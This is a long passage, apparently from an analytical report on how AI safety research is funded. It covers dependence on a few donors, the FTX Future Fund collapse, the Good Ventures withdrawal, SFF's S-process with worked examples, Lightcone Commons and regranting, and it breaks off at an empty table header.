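The comparison between HHMI scientists and prize winners gives some support to having more funders, though it does not test whether a field should have one or many. HHMI was much the smaller funder, spending almost $700 million a year, while the NIH had $28.4 billion in 2007. NIH reviewers gave the HHMI scientists' applications worse scores than the prize winners' applications. The HHMI scientists may have put less effort into them, but they may also have had ideas that the dominant funder's reviewers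 disliked. Either way, a second funder with different rules gave them the freedom to try their ideas.

A very small fund would struggle to copy HHMI's approach. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was unsure of its budget for the next six months, so it could hardly have promised anyone five years of support. Coefficient can make longer commitments, though its new grants to Redwood and Epoch cover only two and three years.

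### A few large grants or many small ones?

Supporters of concentration also argue that some work needs a minimum scale. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* points out that scientists can't build a telescope or a particle accelerator with scattered small grants. AI safety researchers may need a lot of computing power, and Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and for salaries that can attract top staff.

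Studies of ordinary research grants give less support to concentrating money on a few people. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, looked at 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology. They described the relationship between a researcher's funding (*F*) and scientific impact (*I*) as:

*I = aF^b*

The exponent *b* measures how impact changes with grant size. If *b* is 1, doubling the money doubles the impact, and if it is below 1, returns diminish. In animal biology, *b* was 0.40 for the number of papers, so doubling one researcher's funding would be expected to produce about 32% more papers, compared with 100% more if the extra money went to a second, similar researcher.

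They also estimated that two researchers with average grants would together produce 20% more highly cited papers than one researcher with twice as much money. But the amount of funding explained only 3 to 28% of the differences in impact between researchers. For total citations, *b* was 0.73, 0.76 and 1.14 in the three fields, none of them clearly different from 1, so large grants may be as good value as small ones on that measure.

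Research from other countries has mostly had similar results. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, including 19 that examined whether larger grants went with better scientific performance. In 17 of them, performance was worse with larger grants, was unrelated to grant size, or improved less than proportionally beyond some threshold. The other two reported benefits from larger grants but did not check whether those benefits diminished.

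The funding level at which returns diminished varied widely. In one part of the NIH, funding above roughly $300,000 per laboratory was associated with only modest gains, while in another, returns diminished above about $4.5 million per grant. Aagaard and colleagues concluded that grants can be too small as well as too large. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports a similar pattern for research teams, which seem to need about five to eight members but do not reliably become more productive beyond that size.

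None of this shows how large an AI safety grant should be. The Canadian grants paid for individual researchers' supplies, fieldwork and students, so they are a poor guide to whether $160 million is too much for a whole organisation. Most of the studies also measure results by papers and citations, which have the same weaknesses here as in studies of peer review.

These studies also don't test how many funders or grantmakers a field should have. A central funder can spread its money widely. In 2012, Canada's main research council funded 62% of the scientists in the country's universities, traditionally with fairly small grants. Fifty independent funders could concentrate their money if they all gave to the same famous laboratory.

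A shortage of grantmakers pushes a central funder towards large grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's average grant in the year to March 2023 was $34,600. Splitting Resolution's $160 million into grants of that size would take about 4,600 decisions. At ten hours each, those decisions would occupy about 26 grantmakers for a year, which is close to the lower estimate of the number of grantmakers in the whole field.

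## What happens when grantees depend on one funder?

An organisation that gets most of its money from one funder may have to close if that funder leaves. Since 2022, AI safety groups have lost support from one major funder because it went bankrupt, and from another, a couple who still had billions, because they decided to support fewer kinds of work.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, launched the Future Fund in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund planned to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and also gave regrantors their own budgets. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) reports that it had put $132 million into 262 grants and investments by June. Fortune (2022) gives a total of $160 million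 by 1 September.

The Future Fund became the dominant funder of its field within months. Murphy (2022) estimated in *Proposal* that it supplied $157 million of the $223 million given in 2022 to prevent catastrophes and improve the distant future, or about 70%. That category includes AI safety, but the data did not show its share separately.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The same day, the Future Fund's team announced that they had resigned and that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. Bloomberg reported, citing one unnamed source, that grantees would never receive about $90 million they had been expecting.

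Korbinian Kettnaker had started a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October. The Future Fund had approved $158,000 for his fees and living costs but had not yet paid any of it. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He found none, put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year and left on 1 February, as Howcroft reports.

Grantees who had already received their money risked having to return it. In a US bankruptcy, a court can order people to return payments that the bankrupt company made in the 90 days before it filed, and FTX had two years to bring such claims. In February 2023 the company asked recipients of its money to return it by the end of the month and said it might sue those who refused, though it did not mention the Future Fund by name. 1Day Sooner, a charity that works on vaccines and pandemics, told Bloomberg that it was leaving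 a $350,000 grant untouched. It had already spent an earlier $25,000 from one of the bankrupt companies.

The claims reached AI safety groups too. FTX wanted information about at least $6.5 million it had paid to the Center for AI Safety, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, said it had received around $4 million and spent almost all of it before the collapse. It offered FTX a large part of its remaining assets and cash, but FTX refused.

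Other groups returned all their FTX money, including BERI, which supports university research on threats to humanity's survival. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of several effective altruism organisations, settled for $26.8 million, the full amount it had received, according to the Longterm Wiki.

By 2024 the bankrupt FTX companies had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing any of them. Molly, of Open Philanthropy's legal team, pointed out this figure in a court-appointed examiner's report. The total covers donations from the whole FTX group, so only part of it came from AI safety work. FTX's lawyers pursued the largest donations first and decided that the smallest were not worth the expense, but Molly knew of many people with grants below $50,000 who had still received demands.

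Open Philanthropy recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change course. This figure excludes its support for organisations. Nonlinear's emergency fund helped other grantees. People who had never taken FTX money also suffered, because former FTX grantees now needed money from the same remaining funders. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its bar for grants at the end of that year.

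More careful checks might have protected a few grantees. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5 million after looking into the fund, and the research organisation MITRE declined $485,000. Neither explained why. But a lawyer pointed out to Bloomberg that investors with far more resources had examined FTX and missed the fraud, so it seems unreasonable to expect a small research group to find it.

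### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas and, by default, not expand into new ones. The areas it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one programme. It still planned to give more overall.

The foundation said it had taken on too many areas. Each new one took time and energy from its leaders, who wanted to concentrate on strategies they believed in more strongly. It accepted that it was probably passing up good opportunities and hoped other donors would fund some of them. It also said that it had made the decision itself, not the Open Philanthropy staff who recommended its grants.

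In the forum discussion that followed, Moskovitz listed "energy, attention, stress, political influence" as tighter limits than money. He considered bad publicity, which many readers took to be his worry, too narrow an explanation. He felt responsible for what his grantees did but could not know them all, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the matter to its staff. An expert team's good opinion therefore gives a grantee limited protection if the donor can overrule the team.

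Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving, but grantees and commenters said they included wild animals, invertebrates such as shrimp, and digital minds (whether AI systems could matter morally for their own sake). Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said that Good Ventures had supported much of its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals over the previous 18 months. Another foundation agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect research through 2026, but the organisation's other projects in those areas had no secure funding. Lightcone also lost access to Good Ventures' money, although its head believed Lightcone had helped thousands of people working on AI safety.

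A cut of under 5% for the foundation could take away most of a grantee's budget for a programme. By October 2025, Good Ventures had partly changed its mind and was willing to consider work on digital minds again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. That helps groups that survived the funding gap, but not any that closed during it.

Benjamin Todd, who had recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), said in December 2024 that Good Ventures provided over half of AI safety philanthropy and often supplied 80% of a grantee's budget. He guessed that many groups Good Ventures would not fund could reach only about a quarter of the available money. He estimated that these groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did in SFF's latest round.

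If the usual bar is 10 units of good per dollar, projects of a kind that a donor had stopped supporting would have had to offer 15 to 30. A researcher whose project offered 12 units per dollar could lose her funding simply because her work was of that kind. SFF responded to the gaps by allocating over $19 million, more than the $5 million to $15 million it had planned, but Todd thought that was still too little.

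Todd's numbers are rough, and he published them to encourage donations. They also cover more than the 2024 withdrawal, because his list of groups outside Good Ventures' reach included political campaigns, which foundations are not allowed to fund, and organisations that Open Philanthropy had judged to be below its funding bar.

### Does having five funders make a grantee safer?

Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of withdrawing in any year, whatever the others do. A grantee with one funder has a 10% chance of losing everything. A grantee with five equal funders loses most of its budget only if at least three leave in the same year, and the chance of that is:

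*10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.9%*

| Share of budget lost | One funder | Five independent funders | Five funders who leave together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 59% | 90% |
| 20% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| 40% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| 60% or more | 10% | 0.9% | 10% |
| Average loss | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The average loss is the same in every column. With five independent funders, a grantee has a 41% chance of losing some funding, compared with 10% with one funder, but it can usually get through the year by delaying a hire. A group that loses all its funding has to let its staff go, and may not be able to rehire them if it finds new money six months later.

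The last column shows that having five funders offers no extra protection if they all leave together. A crash in technology shares could hurt both Good Ventures, whose fortune came from Facebook, and the OpenAI Foundation, which depends on the value of OpenAI. A scandal at the grantee could drive all its funders away at once. If half of each funder's 10% risk comes from events that would drive out all five, the chance of losing most of the budget is about 5%. Five grantmakers who all distribute Good Ventures' money count as one funder for this purpose.

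A commenter on Murphy's proposal questioned whether a second funder needs to give anything in advance, since it could step in after the first one collapsed. But the commenter acknowledged that staff would feel safer with the second funder already on board, and that this funder would have done its checks before the emergency. Kettnaker had 81 days between FTX's bankruptcy and his college's deadline, while a standard Coefficient Giving investigation takes one to three months. A small grant from a second funder could therefore be useful mainly because it starts the relationship early.

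But the second funder also needs enough money to take over. If Murphy's estimates are right, the field's other funders would have had to give more than three times as much to replace the Future Fund completely.

### What changes even if nobody leaves?

Dependence can also affect grantees whose funding is secure. An adviser to major donors says he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. His account is first-hand, but he runs an advisory business and wants donors to build more large funders. Asking may improve a plan, since Coefficient knows the field well. It does harm if a group drops a plan it has good reason to prefer, but the adviser gives no example of that.

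Lightcone's head said that people at or close to Open Philanthropy had discouraged him, both openly and by implication, from working on SFF and on Lightspeed Grants, which he had designed to bring in more donors. He also said that Open Philanthropy had refused to pay for developing Lightspeed Grants, but conceded that it was reasonable to expect Jaan Tallinn, whose money these schemes distributed, to cover such costs. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear that Open Philanthropy might have discouraged the work, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for time lost in finding other funders.

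It is harder to tell whether grantees hold back criticism. The discussion of the 2024 withdrawal drew 143 comments, many of them hostile, and Lightcone's head wrote there that the foundation's grants as a whole were bad for the world. But Lightcone had already lost access to the foundation's money, so he had less to lose than a current grantee. Another participant reported hearing a lot of frustration with Open Philanthropy over the years, and a lot of praise. A third said he had hardly ever seen anyone criticise Moskovitz. Both impressions could be accurate if people complain only in private, but the two participants may also know different grantees. An anonymous survey of current and former grantees would be better evidence.

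There is some evidence that one funder's views can shape the field's agenda. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore research on digital minds, but Good Ventures declined to pay for it until 2025. Two donors' doubts thus kept the largest source of money away from an entire research question for more than a year. Nobody has shown how many researchers chose other subjects as a result. The danger is greater when one funder pays for nearly all work on a broad problem, because its mistakes can leave whole approaches untried. If it is the only funder of a particular method, that may only mean that other people have found better ones.

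### Why policy groups care who pays

Politicians may want to know who paid for a think tank's report. Coefficient Giving says that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. In policy work, it therefore usually advises donors on giving separately instead of pooling their money. Todd thought there were probably more than 20 think tanks outside the United States working in this area, and said many did not want to appear influenced by an American organisation.

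Better grantmaking cannot solve this problem, because the objection is to the donor. Ten conservative donors could still follow the same adviser's recommendations and give in their own names. But decisions would remain as concentrated as before, and if the arrangement became public, opponents might accuse the donors of acting as a front.

Many of Coefficient's best grantees also want only a minority of their budget to come from any one source. If a grantee caps one funder's share of its budget at *c*, and that funder would like to give more, each outside dollar lets that funder give another *c ÷ (1 − c)* dollars. Each outside dollar therefore brings in another dollar from Good Ventures if the cap is one half, or 50 cents if it is one third.

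### Is outside money worth two to five times as much?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving claimed that it could typically offer outside donors grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant, meaning the least valuable one Good Ventures still makes. The claim does not imply that these grants would be better than Good Ventures' average grant.

Coefficient gives reasons for the range but no calculation. To see what would have to be true for the range to hold, suppose the marginal grant does 10 units of good per dollar, and an outside donor is considering a stronger group that does either 15 or 30.

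| What Good Ventures would do | Value of an outside dollar if the group is worth 15 | If the group is worth 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Fill any gap in the group's budget | 10 | 10 |
| Refuse to fund the group | 15 | 30 |
| Give more, but the group limits it to half | 20 | 50 |

In the first row, the outside dollar only saves Good Ventures a dollar, which it then spends on its marginal grant. A commenter on Murphy's proposal raised this worry about small donations generally. In the last row, the outside dollar draws in a second dollar. If each dollar given to the group does 15 units of good, the two together do 30, but the second would have done 10 elsewhere, so the gain is 20.

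Coefficient's range is therefore plausible for strong groups that limit Good Ventures' share. Groups that Good Ventures refuses to fund would have to be worth 20 to 50 per dollar to reach Coefficient's range. Todd's estimate of a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher suggests that the best excluded groups were in the lower part of that 20 to 50 range, though he was judging an earlier funding round.

Coefficient argues that AI safety is underfunded compared with other risks, and estimates that climate philanthropy is about 20 times larger. This does little to support the figure, because underfunding would also make Good Ventures' marginal grant unusually valuable, and the ratio between its value and that of another donor's grant need not change. Coefficient's arguments about grants that Good Ventures cannot or will not make are stronger. But the foundation had reopened some of the excluded areas by the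 time Coefficient published the claim, and each new donor who funds one of the best remaining opportunities leaves the next donor with a smaller advantage.

### Can every grantee diversify?

Suppose grantee *i* has a budget *Bᵢ* and gets a share *sᵢ* of it from the largest funder. If all their money comes from the field's funders, then:

*(B₁s₁ + B₂s₂ + …) ÷ (B₁ + B₂ + …) = largest funder's giving ÷ total giving*

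Grantees' average dependence on the largest funder, weighted by budget, must equal that funder's share of the field's funding. One grantee can therefore reduce its dependence only if others become more dependent, money arrives from elsewhere or the largest funder gives less.

A commenter on Murphy's proposal gave the example of a donor who gives $150 million to a field while everyone else gives $50 million, so that he supplies 75% of the total. Halving his share would take another $200 million from other donors. Cutting his own giving to $30 million would also halve his share and make the field's funding look healthier, but the field would have $120 million less.

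Coefficient is forecast to direct $1 billion in 2026, and everyone else $852 million. Others would have to give $2 billion to reduce the average grantee's dependence on Coefficient to a third. Murphy suggested that no source should supply more than 10% of a field's money, though he admitted he made the number up. Others would have to give $9 billion to meet that limit.

The objection is correct about the average, but small grantees can still diversify. Suppose a $100 million field has one $90 million organisation and ten groups that spend $1 million each, and the largest funder supplies 54% of every budget. If the ten small groups cut that share to 20%, the large organisation's share rises only to about 58%. A few modest donors could therefore protect all ten small groups, though they would barely change the large organisation's dependence.

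A large organisation can get some protection without a second funder if the first one pays early. A year's expenses in the bank would give it a year to look for a replacement. The funder can also promise a long notice period, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does by supporting scientists for two more years after it decides to drop them. But a funder that collapses may not keep its promises. Fortune reported that another of Bankman-Fried's foundations had agreed to pay the news organisation ProPublica in instalments, but put those due in April 2023 and April 2024 on hold when FTX collapsed. FTX's grantees could not fully rely even on money they had already received, because the bankrupt company could ask for it back.

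## How can several judges share one pot of money?

A few very rich donors can supply most of a field's money and still let many people decide where it goes. Jaan Tallinn has done this since 2019 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which uses a method called the S-process (the "S" stands for simulation). He developed it with Andrew Critch, who sits on the board of the company that runs SFF, and Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone Infrastructure. Each evaluator describes how she would spend the money, and software calculates which grants would result if the funders trusted each evaluator with a share of it.

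### From valuations to grants

The funders first agree on a group of evaluators, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls recommenders. *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* describes six, and each of the last two main rounds had twelve. For each applicant she wants to support, an evaluator draws a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. She sets the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how quickly the value falls in between.

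The software then has the evaluators take turns. On her turn, an evaluator gives a small sum to whichever applicant she thinks would make the best use of the next dollar, taking into account what the others have already given.

Before any money moves, evaluators and funders hold a series of meetings where they argue about the applicants and change their curves, and the software recalculates the grants. The funders also draw curves showing how much money they would entrust to each evaluator. At the end, the funders can accept or change the result, and they can make grants that the process did not endorse.

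Suppose two evaluators, Ana and Ben, each control $150,000 and give it out in instalments of $50,000. Three applicants want $150,000 each: the researcher who studies deception in language models, a training course and a policy group. The table shows how much good per dollar each evaluator expects from each applicant's first, second and third instalments.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values | Average | S-process grant | Grant by average |
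|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 14, 12, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 7, 6, 5 | $150,000 | $0 |
| Training course | 9, 8, 7 | 15, 12, 10 | 12, 10, 8.5 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| Policy group | 8, 7, 6 | 13, 11, 9 | 10.5, 9, 7.5 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

Ana goes first and gives an instalment to the researcher. Ben gives one to the course. Ana then gives the researcher a second instalment, which she values at 12. Ben gives his next instalment to the policy group, because he values its first instalment at 13 and the course's second at 12. On their last turns, Ana completes the researcher's grant and Ben gives the course another $50,000. The researcher gets everything she asked for, although Ben thought her project worthless.

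If Ana and Ben averaged their values instead, all six instalments would go to the other two applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* presents this difference as deliberate. The process favours projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that every evaluator likes.

Averaging may still give the better result. If Ana and Ben are equally good judges who disagree only because of noise, the average is the best estimate of what each project is worth, and by that measure the S-process does about 12% less good than averaging with the same $300,000. The S-process has an advantage only if Ana noticed something that Ben missed, or if Ben's zero means only that he never studied the application. Unread applications are common, since SFF required each evaluator in 2026 to form opinions on only 50 of roughly 200. An average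 that counted every unread application as zero would penalise applicants for being obscure.

Averaging also rewards exaggeration. If Ana claimed that the researcher's instalments were worth 40, 38 and 36, the averages would rise to 20, 19 and 18, and the researcher would be funded first. In the S-process, the same exaggeration would have no effect, because Ana is already giving the researcher her whole budget and cannot spend Ben's.

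The funders' trust in each evaluator matters as much as the curves. If they gave Ben $250,000 and Ana $50,000, the researcher would get $50,000, a third of what she needs.

### What if Ben thinks the project is harmful?

Suppose Ben rates the researcher's project at −20 instead of zero. The average rating falls below zero, which would rule the project out if grants were based on the average, but the S-process makes the same grants as before. Ben can decline to fund the project and try to talk Ana or the funders out of it, but he cannot cancel Ana's grant.

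A method that funds projects with only one enthusiastic supporter therefore leaves the field exposed to the unilateralist's curse. Ana's limited budget gives some protection. She would abandon the researcher if the last instalment looked worse to her than a second instalment for the course, which she values at 8, so her bar is well above zero and keeps out many harmful projects. But this protection weakens as the pot grows, because an evaluator with more to spend also funds projects she values less.

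The evaluators' discussions may help more. In the earlier example of five funders, sharing estimates removed most of the extra risk of funding a harmful project. Evaluators who read each other's notes could get a similar benefit, but only if they revise their curves in response.

### Can people game it?

An evaluator can gain by understating how much she values a project that somebody else will pay for. Suppose Ana values the course's first instalment at 15. If she says so, she pays for it on her first turn, and the researcher gets $100,000. If she says 9 instead, Ben pays for it, and the researcher gets $150,000. The policy group gets $50,000 less as a result.

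Zvi Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter on AI and has been an SFF evaluator four times. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he concedes that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks it would be obvious if they did. The other evaluators can see, for example, that Ana praised the course in meetings but gave it a low value on her curve. Mowshowitz credits the fund with getting evaluators to cooperate and shutting out those who won't. A small group that meets repeatedly can police gaming more easily than a large one.

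Applicants have a different temptation, which is to ask for more. If the value of money to an applicant falls in a straight line from *v* for the first dollar to zero at a total of *M*, an evaluator who stops giving when the value reaches *c* will want the applicant to have:

*grant = M × (1 − c ÷ v)*

With *v* at 20 and *c* at 10, an applicant who could use $300,000 gets $150,000, and one who could use $600,000 gets $300,000. So if evaluators base *M* on the amount requested, doubling the request doubles the grant. A careful evaluator would check whether the second $300,000 is worth having, but that takes time.

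The same formula can give large organisations too little. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by Zach, an evaluator in the 2026 round, describes a smart and experienced colleague whose curves all reached zero by $1.7 million. With the numbers above, that would limit every grant to $850,000, even for an organisation that could use $10 million and should get $5 million. The colleague changed some of the curves after Zach objected. Another evaluator, who thought he might be the colleague, replied that the numbers had made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the critique.

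### Nine minutes per application

SFF asks evaluators for about 30 hours of work. If they spend none of it in meetings, that allows nine minutes for each of 200 applications, or 36 minutes for each of the 50 they must assess. Mowshowitz has always spent longer, sometimes several times as long. In 2026 he still felt very short of time, although he already knew the process and many of the applicants. He thought the process was breaking down because nobody could keep so many applications in mind.

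Zach's account is harsher. He thinks he read no application in full, and says evaluators often worked from AI summaries. Evaluators had to rate their interest in 150 to 200 applications in one hour, or about 20 seconds each. The software lost some of his notes, and many of his colleagues had never made grants. He also complained that evaluators paid too little attention to which groups Good Ventures would have funded anyway.

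Ethan Ashkie, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that operates SFF, disputed some of the details in his reply. He said SFC's edit log showed one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text. He also said that evaluators did divide up the applications for closer study, and that the required workload had grown since 2025 only because there were about 80 more proposals to skim. He warned that a shorter form would attract more careless applications. One reader, who was used to 100-page NIH proposals, thought SFF's form was easy by comparison.

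Even so, both Zach and Mowshowitz consider SFF worthwhile. Zach guessed that its grants produce more than half the value a better system could get from the same budget. Mowshowitz said that better tools, including AI tools, had helped a lot in 2026, and that the opportunities were much better than before. He would have been happy for his choices to receive far more money than the round had available.

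The shortage of time probably helps applicants whom the evaluators already know. In nine minutes, an evaluator can make a sensible decision about someone whose work she has followed for years, but she learns little about a stranger. Zach pointed out that nobody at SFF is responsible for following applicants from year to year, and that by default evaluators don't see what professional grantmakers know. Knowing an applicant personally makes up for some of this missing information. An outsider can still succeed if one evaluator takes the time to investigate, which is better than having to convince a committee.

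Applicants to the main round also waited more than five months, from the 22 April 2026 deadline until SFF published its recommendations on 30 September. Some got money sooner through Speculation Grants, which individuals can approve quickly.

### What happened in 2026

SFF gave $2 million in its first round in late 2019 and expected to distribute about $35 million from its 2025 round. Its grants reflect varied tastes. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), about $29 million of the 2025 money went to AI, and the rest went to biosecurity and unrelated subjects such as fertility, longevity and mathematics.

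The Survival and Flourishing Fund has often given more than it planned. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists 11 rounds from 2019 to 2024. Seven gave out more than the top of their forecast, and the other four roughly matched it. This could be because the forecasts were cautious, or because the funders settle their budgets at the end, after seeing what the evaluators want to support, so a strong set of applications can bring in more money. Settling budgets at the end also means that neither applicants nor evaluators know until very late how large a grant will be.

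SFF expected its main 2026 round to distribute $14 million to $28 million, with Tallinn as the only funder. Dustin Moskovitz then joined him. By mid-October the fund listed $63.13 million for 115 grants, more than twice the top of the expected range, with $34.10 million from Tallinn and $29.03 million from Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021) lists three funders and six evaluators, which contradicts Manifund's description of the 2026 round as the first SFF round with more than one funder.

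The evaluators worked in three groups, or tracks, which SFF called Main, Freedom and Fairness.

| Whose recommendations | Amount, in millions of dollars | Share of the round |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Track | 31.22 | 49% |
| Main Track | 13.49 | 21% |
| Fairness Track | 8.02 | 13% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | 10.40 | 16% |

SFF had expected the Freedom Track to recommend only $2 million to $4 million. Six of the twelve evaluators worked on the Main Track, so at most five people made the Freedom Track's recommendations, and about half of the money followed their judgement. The figure of twelve evaluators therefore overstates how widely decisions were spread. The Synthetic Mean Recommender is a simulated evaluator that, as its name suggests, averages the real ones, so SFF gives some weight to consensus as well as to individual enthusiasm.

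The round also caused a dispute over who could stop a grant. In a statement on 9 September, quoted by Manifund, Ashkie admitted that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that SFC had not taken forward some applications evaluators had recommended. SFC says it won't work with people who spread calls for violence and won't recommend money for work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Zach had complained earlier about confusing new eligibility rules, some meant to limit how much money went to advocacy.

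SFC formed a panel of outside organisations to help it decide about contested grants. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026), SFC asked them to review 30 to 35 proposals and give a positive or negative opinion on each, or abstain. Nine organisations took part, and four agreed to be named: the Center for AI Safety, the Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation.

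SFC at first told evaluators that the panel could approve or veto grants. Ashkie took responsibility for this mistake, and the fund now says the panel only advises. SFC itself can decline to handle any grant, whatever the panel thinks, so in practice an application needs an evaluator who wants it, a funder who trusts that evaluator, and no objection from SFC. SFC's power to decline grants gives the field some of the protection that the S-process lacks, but it also lets one company block an application that would otherwise have been rescued.

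For its panel, SFC invited groups that it had worked with or recommended for funding. It particularly values the views of those active in the same area as the proposed grant. Those groups know the most about the applicant's work, but they may also compete with the applicant for staff, attention and money. SFC usually tells evaluators how many members were for and against a grant, but it shows the individual answers only to its own staff and the funders. That should make the answers franker, but it also means an applicant can't point out a rival's bias.

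SFF expects to consult the panel more often if AI causes more disruption, because it would then expect more projects to carry serious risks.

Even published recommendations were not final. On 3 October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, because it objected to public statements he had made, which it learned of after announcing the grant. He kept a Speculation Grant he had already received. By 15 October, the round's total was about $1.4 million lower than two weeks earlier, and SFF warned that details could change again.

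### A platform open to more funders

Habryka launched Lightcone Commons in July 2026 to offer a similar process to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year. If two people want to fund the same project, they split the bill in proportion to their budgets until one of them thinks the project has enough (Habryka 2026, *Lightcone Commons*). Suppose two funders have equal budgets, and one wants a project to have $100,000 while the other wants it to have $150,000. Each pays $50,000 of the first $100,000, and the funder who wants $150,000 pays the last $50,000 alone.

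Funders can rank projects themselves, follow one or more evaluators, or bring in evaluators of their own. Habryka estimates that a funder would need two or three hours to decide with an evaluator they already trust, about 10 hours to learn which evaluators to trust, or about 50 to choose projects directly. That is little time for someone giving away millions, and the platform hopes this will attract busy people who have recently become rich from AI companies. Mowshowitz fears that such donors would otherwise choose safe, conventional grants or give their money to cautious foundations that all make the same mistakes.

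The Commons drops several things that SFF's evaluators disliked. Its evaluators do not have to look at every application or attend meetings, and they can stick to subjects they know. The form has four required sections. The platform has no panel, and funders and evaluators cannot block each other's grants, although Habryka may refuse to handle a payment if a funder sends it through his organisation.

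That freedom makes the Commons more exposed to harmful projects than SFF is. An evaluator who never talks to the others won't hear their warnings, though funders may trust her less as a result. Evaluators also receive 2% of the money directed through them. On a $45 million round, that would be up to $900,000, or an average of $60,000 for each of the 15 confirmed evaluators. The fee pays for work that others do for less, but it also gives evaluators a reason to compete for funders' confidence, and funders may trust a bold, persuasive evaluator more than an accurate one.

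By 1 November 2026, the Commons had published no list of grants from its first round. The estimate on its website was about $45 million in grants, up from $15–25 million at launch. Recommendations had been due around 23 October, and the platform seems to have told at least some applicants the outcome. Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events, announced on 1 November that the funders had decided to grant it $275,000. That is the only result Manifund reports, and one grant is much too little evidence to show whether the method led to good choices.

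Habryka first planned a round every three months, but the Commons now aims for one a month. The second round should close in mid-December. Monthly rounds would help applicants who can't wait five months, but evaluators may struggle to keep up. Habryka told them to expect at least 20 to 30 hours of work per quarterly round. At that rate, monthly rounds would take at least 240 to 360 hours a year, so each one will need to take much less time.

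### What stays concentrated?

In both schemes, decision-making is less concentrated than funding. Tallinn and Moskovitz supplied all the money for SFF's main round in 2026. They also accounted for about $15 million of the $24.3 million (62%) on the Commons' launch list, though Tallinn would give his $10 million only if other funders gave another $10 million. The Commons has since stopped publishing most funders' amounts, so outsiders can't tell who funded the increase to $45 million.

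Moskovitz's arrival at SFF has both benefits and drawbacks for grantees. Suppose an organisation gets half its budget from Coefficient Giving and half from SFF. If all the Coefficient money comes from Good Ventures, and Moskovitz pays 46% of the SFF half, the same share he paid of the whole round, then 73% of the budget depends on his fortune. The organisation might survive a rejection by one of its two grantmakers, but it would be in serious trouble if Moskovitz stopped giving.

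The judges overlap too. Mowshowitz evaluates for both schemes. The Commons' evaluators include Habryka and Caleb Parikh, who both made grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, and Lowe Lundin, who runs its successor. A researcher whom those people have already rejected may have the same people read her application on the new platform. They could change their minds, or another evaluator could support her, but she would get fewer new opinions than the list of fifteen evaluators suggests.

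At SFF, the funders agree on who the judges will be. At the Commons, Habryka selects every evaluator except those whom funders bring with them, and he is an evaluator himself. A reader of Mowshowitz's post pointed out that Habryka's organisation, Lightcone, has often had to raise money for its own survival, so the field would be relying on a fragile intermediary. Habryka intends to release the code within a few months of starting, which would let someone else run a copy if Lightcone failed or funders lost confidence in his choices.

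## What have regrantors and small funds achieved?

Evaluators in the S-process read from one pool of applications, and software calculates their grants jointly. In regranting, a funder gives several people a budget each, and every regrantor makes grants on her own judgement, without needing a shared process.

### Who gets a budget, and who checks the grants?

Most regrantors have another job in the field and find projects through the people they meet there. The FTX Future Fund, which made regranting well known, wanted regrantors with good ideas that it would probably miss. It favoured people who lacked easy access to money, and expected to give no budget to many of the effective altruists it most admired (*The Future Fund’s Regranting Program*, 2022).

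Regrantors recommend grants from money they do not own. At the Future Fund, staff screened recommended grants for possible harm, conflicts of interest and legal problems before paying them. They did not assess whether a grant was the best use of the money, so a harmless but useless project could pass. They were less likely to approve grants to organisations that other effective altruist funders already supported.

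If a grant fails, the funder bears the loss, but the regrantor may lose influence or income. The Future Fund paid its regrantors according to the amount and quality of their grantmaking, and partly according to whether it later funded the same projects itself.

Manifund, which copied the method in 2023, argues in *Regranting in 2026* (2026) that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because everyone knows a few excellent projects that others have overlooked but eventually runs out of them. If that is right, a funder should prefer many small budgets to a few large ones.

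The table compares the three main programmes.

| | Future Fund, 2022 | Manifund, 2023 to mid-2026 | SFF Speculation Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
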